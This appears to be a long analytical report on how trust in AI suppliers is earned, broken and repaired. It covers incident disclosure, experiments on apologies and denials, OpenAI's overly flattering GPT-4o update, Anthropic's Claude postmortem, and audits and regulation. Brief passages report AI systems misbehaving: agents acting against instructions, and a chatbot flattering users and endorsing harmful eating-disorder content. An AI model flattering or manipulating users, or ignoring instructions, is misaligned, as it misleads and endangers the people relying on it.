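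Outsiders can also estimate how much a company is holding back. If researchers independently discover ten incidents that the company already knew about, and it had published eight of them beforehand, it probably publishes about 80% of the incidents it knows about. This assumes that researchers are as likely to find published incidents as unpublished ones, and ten is a small sample. But unlike a count of the company's own reports, this method uses evidence that the company doesn't control.

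OpenAI did badly on this measure at first. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that it acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September it had also notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents. One incident can affect many organisations, so the number of notices doesn't show how many incidents, if any, OpenAI was hiding. Finding out would require matching the notices to the published cases, and only OpenAI has the full list.

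Sacrifices are harder to fake than reports. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused internal access to a model after seeing new kinds of failure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz that the company had also paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. If so, OpenAI gave up time in a race against competitors. But outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for this, and a pause can also serve its commercial interests, since few customers want an agent that ignores instructions.

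A pause would be more convincing if the company had published beforehand which test results would trigger it and had let someone else run the tests. On a smaller scale, a bank can ask the software firm to promise to report any serious fault within five days and to refund a month's fees for each late report. If the firm then discloses that one of its reports was late and pays the refund, the bank learns more about the firm's integrity than it could from any statement of values.

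## Breach and repair: what can be restored after a failure

Trust repair is whatever a trustee does to restore trust after a failure, as when a software firm admits that it reported a fault late and pays the refund. What works depends partly on what failed. If a bank's lending product misjudges self-employed applicants, the product's maker has failed in ability. If the maker knew about the problem and kept quiet until the bank had renewed its contract, it has failed in integrity, and the bank has reason to doubt everything else the maker has told it.

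### Why the two failures lead to different conclusions

According to Kim, Ferrin and colleagues in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), people assume that a capable person sometimes does badly but that an incapable one can't do well, so one failure reveals little about ability. People also assume that an honest person never cheats but that a dishonest one often behaves honestly, perhaps because somebody is watching. One dishonest act therefore reveals much more about integrity than one honest act does.

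Invented figures can illustrate how large the difference can be. Suppose a good coding tool gets 15% of its answers wrong and a bad one 40%. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds that the tool is bad by about 2.7 (0.40 / 0.15), and each right answer divides them by about 1.4 (0.85 / 0.60), so three right answers offset one wrong answer. Now suppose an honest supplier hides 1% of its serious faults and a dishonest one hides 30%. Each hidden fault multiplies the odds that the supplier is dishonest by 30, while each fault the supplier reports openly divides them by only about 1.4 (0.99 / 0.70).

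The supplier would therefore have to report ten faults to make up for hiding one. A programmer can get three right answers from a coding tool in a few minutes, but a supplier with two serious faults a year would need five years to report ten, and by then its customers might doubt its ability rather than its honesty.

The theory may fit people better than products. Dietvorst's participants thought humans learned from mistakes better than a statistical model did, so they may be less willing to excuse an occasional failure by a machine than by a person.

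### Apology and denial

Kim and colleagues tested the theory with a video of a job interview. They asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a tax accountant. In the video, a recruiter told the candidate that people at her last firm had accused her of understating a client's income on a tax return. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

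In a second experiment, 444 students saw the same interviews and then read a memo saying that the state accountancy board had either found her guilty or cleared her. The table gives the students' average willingness to hire her, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Accusation and outcome | She apologised | She denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, truth unknown | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Dishonesty, truth unknown | 3.57 | 4.45 |
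| Ignorance, found guilty | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Dishonesty, found guilty | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Ignorance, cleared | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Dishonesty, cleared | 4.38 | 5.67 |

While the truth was unknown, an apology worked better after an accusation of ignorance, and a denial worked better after one of dishonesty. The difference was larger when students rated the accused woman's integrity. When she was accused of dishonesty, they rated her integrity at 2.73 if she apologised and 4.39 if she denied the accusation. The pattern did not appear in two of the first experiment's five measures, her perceived competence and the students' willingness to take a risk on her.

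Neither response repaired trust completely. In a pilot study with 71 other students, willingness to hire her fell from 5.28 to 3.26 after the accusation of ignorance and from 4.84 to 2.00 after the accusation of dishonesty. The better response in each case raised it to about 4.5.

A third option, declining to comment, combines the weaknesses of the other two. In two experiments reported in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) found that it was a poor response to both kinds of failure because it neither disputes guilt nor offers hope of improvement. Cruise declined to comment when Forbes asked about the dragging.

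### What a guilty party may learn from this

The results seem to favor lying. In the second experiment, students rated the integrity of a candidate guilty of dishonesty at 2.72 if she had denied it and 2.63 if she had confessed, so lying did not lower her integrity rating. Hiring was the main exception. If the two experiments are comparable, denying a dishonest act raises a guilty candidate's hiring score by 0.88 points if nobody learns the truth and lowers it by 1.25 if they do. On average, lying raises the score when the chance of exposure is below about 41%.

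A false denial can preserve trust, but only by misleading people about whether the company deserves it. The denial is also a second breach of integrity, and customers who believe it go on taking a risk they would refuse if they knew the truth. Kim and colleagues think it is irrational to penalise false denials so little, and suggest that managers give people stronger reasons to be honest.

A falsely accused supplier can act on these findings in good conscience and should deny the charge plainly, because the candidate who apologised for dishonesty and was later cleared did much worse than the one who had denied it. The findings also give customers a reason to ask for evidence before accepting a denial.

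Both experiments involved strangers and imaginary jobs. They also used the same incorrect tax return for both accusations, so the students' conclusions depended on how it was described to them. Suppliers and their critics often argue over how to describe a failure too, because persuading customers that it was an honest mistake restores much of their trust.

### Repeated failures

An apology may work after the first failure but not after the third. In a 2023 study by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, 240 people worked alongside a robot that made mistakes and then offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise, Innovation Toronto reports. After three mistakes and three attempts at repair, none of the four had fully restored trust, according to the University of Michigan, where both researchers worked.

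The title *Three strikes and you are out!* is a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the robot kept making mistakes, so people may not have had time to recover their trust before the next one. They also had good reason not to trust it again, because a robot that apologises three times and fails three times has given them good evidence that its apologies don't predict better work. The experiment shows that words can't make up for repeated failure, but not whether a long run of good work could.

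*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. A supplier that promises a failure will never happen again therefore needs to be surer of its engineering than one that only says what went wrong.

### When the system really improves

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tried to separate the effect of repair messages on trust from the effect of improved accuracy. Their 300 participants watched a simulated AI name shapes or animals, some of them too obscure for people to check. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten rounds, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Before the last ten, participants read an apology, a denial, a promise, a notice of an update to the AI's model, or nothing.

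Trust fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale during the bad rounds. When accuracy returned to 80%, people who had read no message regained only part of that trust. People who read a notice of an update ended up about 0.7 points higher than those who read nothing, and above their own starting level. Trust was higher after an apology than after a denial, but it was only about 0.3 points higher than after no message, a difference that could be due to chance.

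The AI improved equally in every group, so the notice itself produced the extra trust. This is a problem because a developer can publish such a notice without updating anything. Its readers also had no good reason to trust the AI more than at the start, since its accuracy had only returned to the original 80%.

Denial did worst in Pareek's experiment, but in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) it was best at preventing a loss of trust. This may be because Pareek's participants could see that the AI had called a rectangle a circle, while the delivery robot blamed the room information it had received, which is harder for a customer to check.

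Long explanations repaired trust best in the delivery study. But they also mentioned a remedy, such as a staff member cleaning the robot's camera lens, so it is unclear whether people valued the explanation or the remedy.

### Chatbots that apologise or correct themselves

In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared a chatbot's apologies after it gave a biased answer, made something up or got a fact wrong. They generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake to routine or sympathetic ones, though preferences varied with the error and the person. Some participants found the responses too long. The study didn't test responses without an apology, and the apology people prefer may not be the one that leads them to rely on the chatbot sensibly.

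A chatbot may keep more of a user's trust if it corrects its own mistake than if another source does. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which told them something false, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the conversation, Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot corrected the error. All three corrections reduced people's belief in the false statement about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, 4.79 when the expert chatbot did and 4.76 when the web page did.

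Sen and Lee found that self-correction did better than the alternatives. They also conclude that it leaves a chatbot's credibility undamaged, but they can't show this because they did not measure trust before the error or include a group that saw no error. Some participants in the self-correction group said their trust had not fully returned. Sen and Lee also cite Pareek's result as evidence that demonstrating an improvement persuades people more than promising one, but all of Pareek's groups saw the same demonstration.

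Self-correction deserves some credit if a chatbot can find its own errors. Drew could not, because the researchers had scripted both the error and the correction. Participants who said that Drew "learns" had reached a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence. To get the same effect honestly, a supplier would have to count how many of its own errors the chatbot corrects before anyone complains.

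### OpenAI and the flattering update

Developers' real failures are messier than these experiments, partly because users often notice them first. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. Some of its responses were dangerous. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, Bloomberg reported that when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, ChatGPT supplied lines celebrating hunger.

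By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce its flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then explained itself twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, and promised better training and testing. Willison (2025) called this account, which described a failure of ability, "relatively thin". A user replying on OpenAI's forum, under the heading *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, saw a failure of integrity instead, calling the flattery manipulation and complaining that there was no accountability.

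In the second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, OpenAI admitted much more. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal keeping flattery in check. Its checks before release did not include a test for flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI wrote that it made "the wrong call" by releasing the model anyway because the users who tried it had liked it.

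The admission about the testers is better evidence of integrity than the rest, because outsiders might never have learned of the testers' doubts. It also makes the failure look worse, because OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged flattery, and the company had let users' approval outweigh a warning from people who knew those principles well.

OpenAI promised to test for flattery, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when other results looked good, and to announce even subtle updates. Outsiders can check the last promise, since an unannounced update may show in the model's answers, but they can't easily check whether a tester's concerns have blocked a release.

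Willison was delighted with the second account, but one well-informed reader's approval is weak evidence that trust returned, and OpenAI published no measurement of it. A measurement would have been hard to interpret, because the users in OpenAI's trial had liked the faulty model, and some people's trust in ChatGPT probably rose when it should have fallen. For them, a good repair would have started by lowering their trust in the answers they had received that weekend, but neither account advised users to reconsider those answers.

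### Anthropic and the faults in Claude

In August 2025 users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only late in the month. On 12 September it announced on its status page, under *Model output quality*, that it had found the causes. Five days later it published a detailed report, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which described three separate faults.

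| Fault | Began | What a user might notice | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers, often several in a row | 4 September |
| A server setting was wrong | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A bug sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | A request that failed once and then worked | 4 and 12 September |

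The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

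Anthropic admitted that its tests had not caught the problems users were reporting and that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a test has 500 questions, and the model normally gets 90% right but only 50% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the score drops by 0.3 percentage points, which is too small to detect when the test's standard error is 1.3 points. If 16% do, the score drops by 6.4 points, which the test should detect.

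Individual users could notice the problem much sooner, because someone whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. For that user, Claude really had become much worse, although its average performance had barely changed. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made such complaints harder to investigate.

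Anthropic said it had built more sensitive tests and would run tests continuously on the systems that customers use. It also promised tools for investigating complaints without giving up users' privacy. It did not offer customers refunds in the report.

Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Doing so secretly would have been a failure of integrity, so Anthropic was admitting a failure of ability while denying one of integrity, the combination that Kim's students responded to best. A guilty company would have done the same, so the denial isn't evidence of innocence. The technical detail is more useful because it accounts for odd symptoms that deliberate cost-cutting would not obviously produce, such as Thai characters in English answers. But outsiders still can't check Anthropic's claim that it never reduces quality for those reasons.

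Willison welcomed the detail, though he thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had taken a notable hit. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that other readers discussed how hard it is to run one service on three kinds of hardware. These reactions suggest that Anthropic's report persuaded some technical readers about the causes. Like OpenAI, Anthropic published nothing showing whether its customers' trust recovered.

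### Whether broken trust takes forever to repair

Siau and Wang end their article by saying that trust takes "time to build, seconds to break, and forever to repair", but they give no evidence. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), a review of psychological theories, similarly asserts that a single major failure can make trust collapse permanently. But it also says that compensation and commitments with clear timelines can repair severe failures, which is hard to reconcile with permanent collapse.

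At least some of the trust lost after a failure can generally be restored. Kim's candidate recovered much of the students' trust within one interview. In Pareek's study, which typically took about 14 minutes, participants who read that the model had been updated ended up trusting the AI more than they had at the start. Better accuracy alone restored only part of the trust. But the participants in both studies had little to lose. None of them had missed a deadline because of the AI or taken its advice about an illness, and neither study followed people for months.

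Trust can also stay broken simply because people leave. Esterwood told the University of Michigan that a robot that improves after a mistake may never get the chance to show it. A programmer who gave up on Claude in August 2025 would not have seen it working properly in October, so her distrust could last for years without any further failure.

Repair after a breach of integrity should also take longer, because each honest act is only weak evidence of integrity. A few prompt reports about harmless incidents can't make up for OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare portal. A supplier can shorten the process by giving outsiders more to check, for example by letting an auditor see all its fault records instead of waiting for customers to see it report faults honestly one at a time.

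### When use returns without trust

Returning customers don't prove that a supplier has repaired trust, though suppliers may be tempted to think so. OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when it withdrew the update that had made the chatbot flatter users. If most of them were still using it a month later, some would have stayed because they had forgiven the company, and others because they had never noticed the flattery or had no convenient alternative.

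Suppose a bank uses an AI lending product to process 1,000 applications a month, and its officers review 200 of the recommendations. After a serious fault, they review all 1,000. The supplier's usage figures stay the same, even though the bank's trust has collapsed. If the officers are down to 400 reviews a month after a year, some trust has returned, provided the bank cut the reviews because of good results and not because it was short of staff.

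The bank may be right never to go back to 200. Even if the supplier has fixed the fault completely, the bank has learned that the supplier's tests can miss a fault for weeks. The bank can trust the product's accuracy again as soon as new tests support it, but it should not trust the supplier's monitoring again until the supplier has caught some faults before its customers did.

Customers with no alternative will stay whether or not the repair has worked. To find out whether it has, a supplier could let customers cancel without penalty for three months after a serious failure and help them move their data to a competitor. Some would leave, but the others' decision to stay would be better evidence that the repair had worked.

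## Institutions: contracts, audits and law as grounds for trust

A bank that doubts its AI supplier can retest the product or switch to a competitor, but a loan applicant can rarely do either and may not know that the bank uses AI. If she has good reason to trust the bank's decision, it is probably because someone else can check the product and make the bank or its supplier correct any problems. Confidence in such safeguards is called structural assurance, and whether it is justified depends on the institutions that provide them.

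### How people can trust what they cannot judge

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that most people are subject to many AI systems that they did not choose and often can't identify. They can't assess these systems one by one, and because they can't avoid them either, their distrust puts little pressure on companies to improve. The paper criticizes research on trust in AI for focusing mostly on users who get to know one system and decide whether to rely on it.

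Sociologists have studied a similar problem. A patient does not examine a surgeon's training, because she believes that hospitals and regulators keep out people who can't operate. Knowles and Richards think the public could come to trust AI in the same way, without having to trust any particular system. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. There is a rule that a checker can apply. "Be fair" is too vague, but a limit on how far refusal rates may differ between equally creditworthy men and women is not.
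2. A competent checker has the documents needed to find out whether a product meets the rule.
3. Somebody can punish a breach or take the product off the market.
4. The public knows about all this and sees it working.

A little arithmetic shows why the checker and the sanction need each other. Suppose a supplier saves $40,000 by skipping a required fairness test, and a checker would discover this with probability *d*. A supplier that cares only about money will run the test if the penalty *F* is large enough that

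*dF* > 40,000.

If the checker finds one breach in five, the penalty has to exceed $200,000, and if nobody checks, no penalty is large enough to deter a breach. Principles without checks or penalties seem to do little. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, cite research in which knowing about principles for responsible AI did not change what practitioners did. In their own survey of 130 practitioners and interviews with ten, developers consulted outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers and complying with rules.

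Without public knowledge, people have no reason to trust a safe product more, even though that knowledge does not make the product safer. Knowles and Richards want companies and regulators to announce when they find and withdraw a harmful system. On this view, California's suspension of Cruise's permits could have strengthened trust in robotaxis generally while destroying trust in Cruise. Publicity can also reduce trust. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) describes how the UK began publishing annual reports on animal experiments to show that scientists were trustworthy, but the reports seem only to have increased mistrust.

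Knowles and Richards also claim that explaining to the public how AI works would erode trust, because it implies that ordinary people must judge the technology for themselves. This is plausible for explanations of a model's inner workings. But an applicant who wants to find an error in her file needs to see the facts the bank used, and an auditor who checks the product as a whole may never look at her case. Knowles and Richards accept that people should be able to challenge AI systems, and expect lawsuits to build a body of precedents.

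Their paper's main claim is that the public distrusts AI because regulation is weak, not because people don't understand the technology. The paper is theoretical, so this claim remains a hypothesis. People can also trust an authority that does not deserve it. Laux and colleagues add that groups that have historically faced discrimination may reasonably distrust credentials that everyone else accepts.

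### What the main instruments warrant

Contracts, management standards, the EU's AI Act and the recent White House accord all offer some assurance, but they differ at each of the four steps.

| | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier contract | Bank and supplier | Mostly the bank | Refund, damages or cancellation | Usually nothing |
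| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies | A certifier that the company pays | Loss of the certificate | The certificate |
| EU AI Act, for credit products | EU legislators | Mainly the developer, with regulators able to step in | Fines or withdrawal from sale | A CE marking |
| White House accord | The companies and the White House | An auditor that the company hires | No legal penalty | No report that companies must publish |

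A contract gives the bank grounds to expect compensation if the product fails in a way the contract covers. In the earlier lending example, the bank earned 1 unit on a good loan and lost 9 on a bad one, so it needed a product that was right more than 90% of the time. If the supplier agrees to refund 4 of the 9 units, the threshold falls to 5/6, or about 83%. A product that is right 85% of the time now earns the bank 0.1 units per loan on average, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

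The supplier's willingness to sign is also evidence that its product is good. The refund would cost the supplier 0.6 units per loan if the product is right 85% of the time, but 0.2 if it is right 95% of the time, so a supplier that knows its product is poor will be reluctant to offer the refund. Applicants gain nothing from this contract, because it compensates the bank for bad loans but pays nothing when the product wrongly rejects a good applicant.

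ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, including who is responsible for it, how they assess risks and how they correct problems. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate is evidence that the software firm has a procedure for considering how its lending product might harm applicants. It does not show that the product is accurate for self-employed people, because a firm can follow a sensible procedure and still build a poor model.

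The AI Act deals with products more directly, banning some uses of AI and treating others as high-risk, including systems that assess whether people are creditworthy. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer has to complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. The developer then adds a CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU rules. For a credit product, the developer can carry out the assessment itself, so the marking is mainly the developer's own declaration, though a false one has legal consequences.

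The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. A bank that buys a lending product before the December 2027 date can ask for the same evidence in its contract, but the Act does not yet oblige the developer to produce it.

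### What an audit can establish

An independent audit can give outsiders grounds for trust that they could not obtain themselves, because the auditor sees confidential material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the companies with the most capable models. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, so even an honest and competent auditor today could miss a deliberate lie.

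The scope of an audit matters as much as its depth. A model may pass every test while the company lets its staff use a more dangerous version internally. Knowles and Richards similarly argue that a biased model may do no harm if the surrounding system corrects for the bias, and that a good model can be part of a bad system. So the lending bank would learn little from an audit of the model maker about the product it bought from the software firm.

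Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. If an auditor tested the lending product in March and the supplier replaced its model in April, the bank should treat the March report as a record of the old model. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes a new service from an American accounting body and the company AIUC that combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly tests of its AI agents. Her firm sells AI assurance and stands to gain if this market grows, but retesting makes sense for products that keep changing.

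### The White House accord

Six American companies are about to hire auditors under an agreement that leaves most of these questions open. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and an independent committee of the board. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord's promise that these steps will give the companies, their customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended".

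The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord has no common auditor or prescribed testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. Desai adds that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same commitment with very different audits.

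CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to check against.

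Judged by the four steps, the accord is weakest on sanctions and public knowledge. Auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditors' findings. A customer may learn that a company has an auditor but not whether the auditor was satisfied. The accord could still help inside the companies, because a board that has received a written warning will find it harder to claim later that it did not know.

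It may also lead to firmer rules. According to the text, requiring these steps by law may make sense "over time". Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois already requires safety audits and that California has passed laws setting up a process for validating AI auditors.

### Auditors paid by those they audit

An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can turn into "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Evaluators who take no fee may feel similar pressure, because they need the company's goodwill to get access to its next model. A favourable report can also mislead, according to Desai, if the auditor helped design the controls it is checking or if the company kept its biggest risks out of the audit's scope.

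A company that is free to choose its auditor can shop around for a favourable report. Suppose that each of five auditors would wrongly pass a bad product one time in five, independently of the others. A developer that takes a bad product to all five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one favourable report. If the developer publishes only a favourable report, that report is very weak evidence that the product is good, even if every auditor is honest.

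Investors find audited accounts useful even though companies pay their own auditors, but financial auditing has protections that AI auditing mostly lacks, including compulsory audits, standard terms and official oversight. The United States set up a board to inspect the auditors of public companies after accounting scandals such as Enron. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The group also wants auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Several of its members work for organisations that assess AI models, which would gain from more auditing but also face more scrutiny under these proposals.

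Another reply is that somebody else could pay the auditor, such as insurers, regulators, large customers or the whole industry through a levy. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a good reason to want the truth, but only about losses they might have to cover. An insurer that covers the bank's bad loans, for example, has no reason to pay an auditor to look for sound applicants the product rejected. Brundage and colleagues find little evidence on how well these alternatives work and recommend none of them yet.

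Changing who pays for audits would not solve the shortage of auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that assess the safety of the most capable models together have only a few hundred full-time staff. Ordinary audit firms can examine a company's governance, but many will need outside help to judge how a model behaves.

### Whether acceptable risk is trustworthiness

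The AI Act's legal basis is the EU's power to keep its single market working, and Tropmann-Frick and colleagues explain that legislators saw trust as a condition for selling AI across borders. But in the binding articles, they find trustworthiness mentioned only in the statement of purpose and a provision on voluntary codes of conduct. Although legislators tried to make products trustworthy and hoped that trust would follow, *Beyond Trustworthy AI* observes that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust.

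Laux and colleagues object that the EU has confused being trustworthy with posing an acceptable risk. The European Commission's 2021 proposal, which they analyse, bans AI with unacceptable risks and requires any risk remaining in a high-risk system to be acceptable. It mostly leaves developers, who want to sell the product, to decide what is acceptable. For example, a software firm might accept that its product wrongly rejects one sound applicant in 50, but the applicants, who were not asked, might find that rate unacceptable.

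They also object that a label earned before anyone has used the product can't show that it is trustworthy. Trustworthiness, they argue, has to be established repeatedly, through checks, communication and holding people to account. They limit their analysis to public services, where people often have no alternative provider, but the point applies equally to an applicant with only one bank to go to.

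*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* reads the Act more favourably. Few people can assess a product themselves, so the Act divides the work: developers manage the risks and certify the product, regulators oversee the certification, and everyone else uses the CE marking as a shortcut. The final Act also requires developers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after sale, and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them. These provisions partly answer the complaint about timing.

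It leaves open who decides. A law has to draw a line somewhere, and "acceptable risk" is a reasonable test for whether a firm may sell a product, but it is a mistake to treat every product that passes as trustworthy. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues more accurately suggest that acceptable risk is at best necessary for trustworthiness, not sufficient. A bank avoids this mistake if it reads the CE marking as permission to sell and then tests the product on its own customers.

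### Whether regulation raises trust

In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 70% thought AI regulation was needed, while 46% were willing to trust AI systems. KPMG sells advice and assurance on AI, so the result suits its business. More importantly, people who want AI regulated may not trust it more once it is regulated.

Comparing countries with and without such laws would not settle this, because distrust can cause regulation. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer examined AI, aviation, genetically modified organisms, disinformation and self-checkouts in shops. They found that distrust tends to accompany political controversy, which often leads to regulation, and they think distrust probably helped cause the EU's regulation of AI. Suppose a law raises the share of people who trust AI from 40% to 45% in one country, while in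 another 60% trust AI and nobody sees a need for a law. Trust would still be 15 percentage points lower in the country with the law, even though the law raised it.

When the EU was drafting the Act, there was little research on the people it is meant to reassure. In April 2022, Laux and colleagues searched for studies of trust in public-sector AI and kept 33 empirical papers, none of which had EU citizens as participants. Results from other countries are mixed. In an American survey they discuss, people had low to moderate trust in governments and companies to manage AI, but this trust did not predict whether they supported developing it. In a Japanese study, more people trusted an AI-assisted plan for nursing care if they heard that a human remained involved. Laux and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit this by adding a human with no real influence.

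A law's effect on trust probably depends on what it regulates. In *Regulating for trust*, Tamò‐Larrieux, Guitton and colleagues (2024) analyse 16 factors that affect trust in AI and automation. They conclude that regulation is more likely to influence trust when it limits the tasks AI may perform than when it tries to make people aware that they tend to rely too much on machines.

The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties gives researchers time for a better test. They could question the same people before and after December 2027, in the EU and in similar countries outside it, about their trust in products the duties cover and products they don't. They would also need to check whether trust rises more for products that meet the requirements than for products that don't. If it rises equally for both, the law will have raised trust without helping people choose whom to trust.

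### Whether assurance creates trust or replaces it

Trust involves accepting vulnerability, so a safeguard that removes the vulnerability should also remove the need for trust. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues report a philosophical version of this argument, in which someone who knew everything about a trustee would only have to calculate the risk. The refund in the lending example has a similar effect. The bank can use a product it expects to be wrong 15% of the time because it will get some of its money back.

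But the bank now depends on the supplier to pay. If the chance of payment is *s*, the average refund on a bad loan is 4*s*, and the product is worth using only if

0.85 − 0.15 × (9 − 4*s*) > 0

which means that *s* must exceed about 83%. In a recession, many borrowers may default at once and every customer may claim at the same time, just when the supplier can least afford it. The contract has replaced trust in the product's accuracy with trust in the supplier's finances. Audits and laws similarly shift trust to auditors and regulators. This is an improvement if the bank can judge a supplier's accounts, or an auditor's record, better than it can judge an AI model.

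Assurance can also help trust develop. A bank might be willing to try an unknown supplier's product only with a refund clause. The bank can then judge from its own results whether the product deserves more trust.

Timely fault reports under the contract are less helpful for judging the supplier's integrity, since the supplier may send them only to avoid a penalty. The bank will learn more when a fault arises that the contract does not cover.
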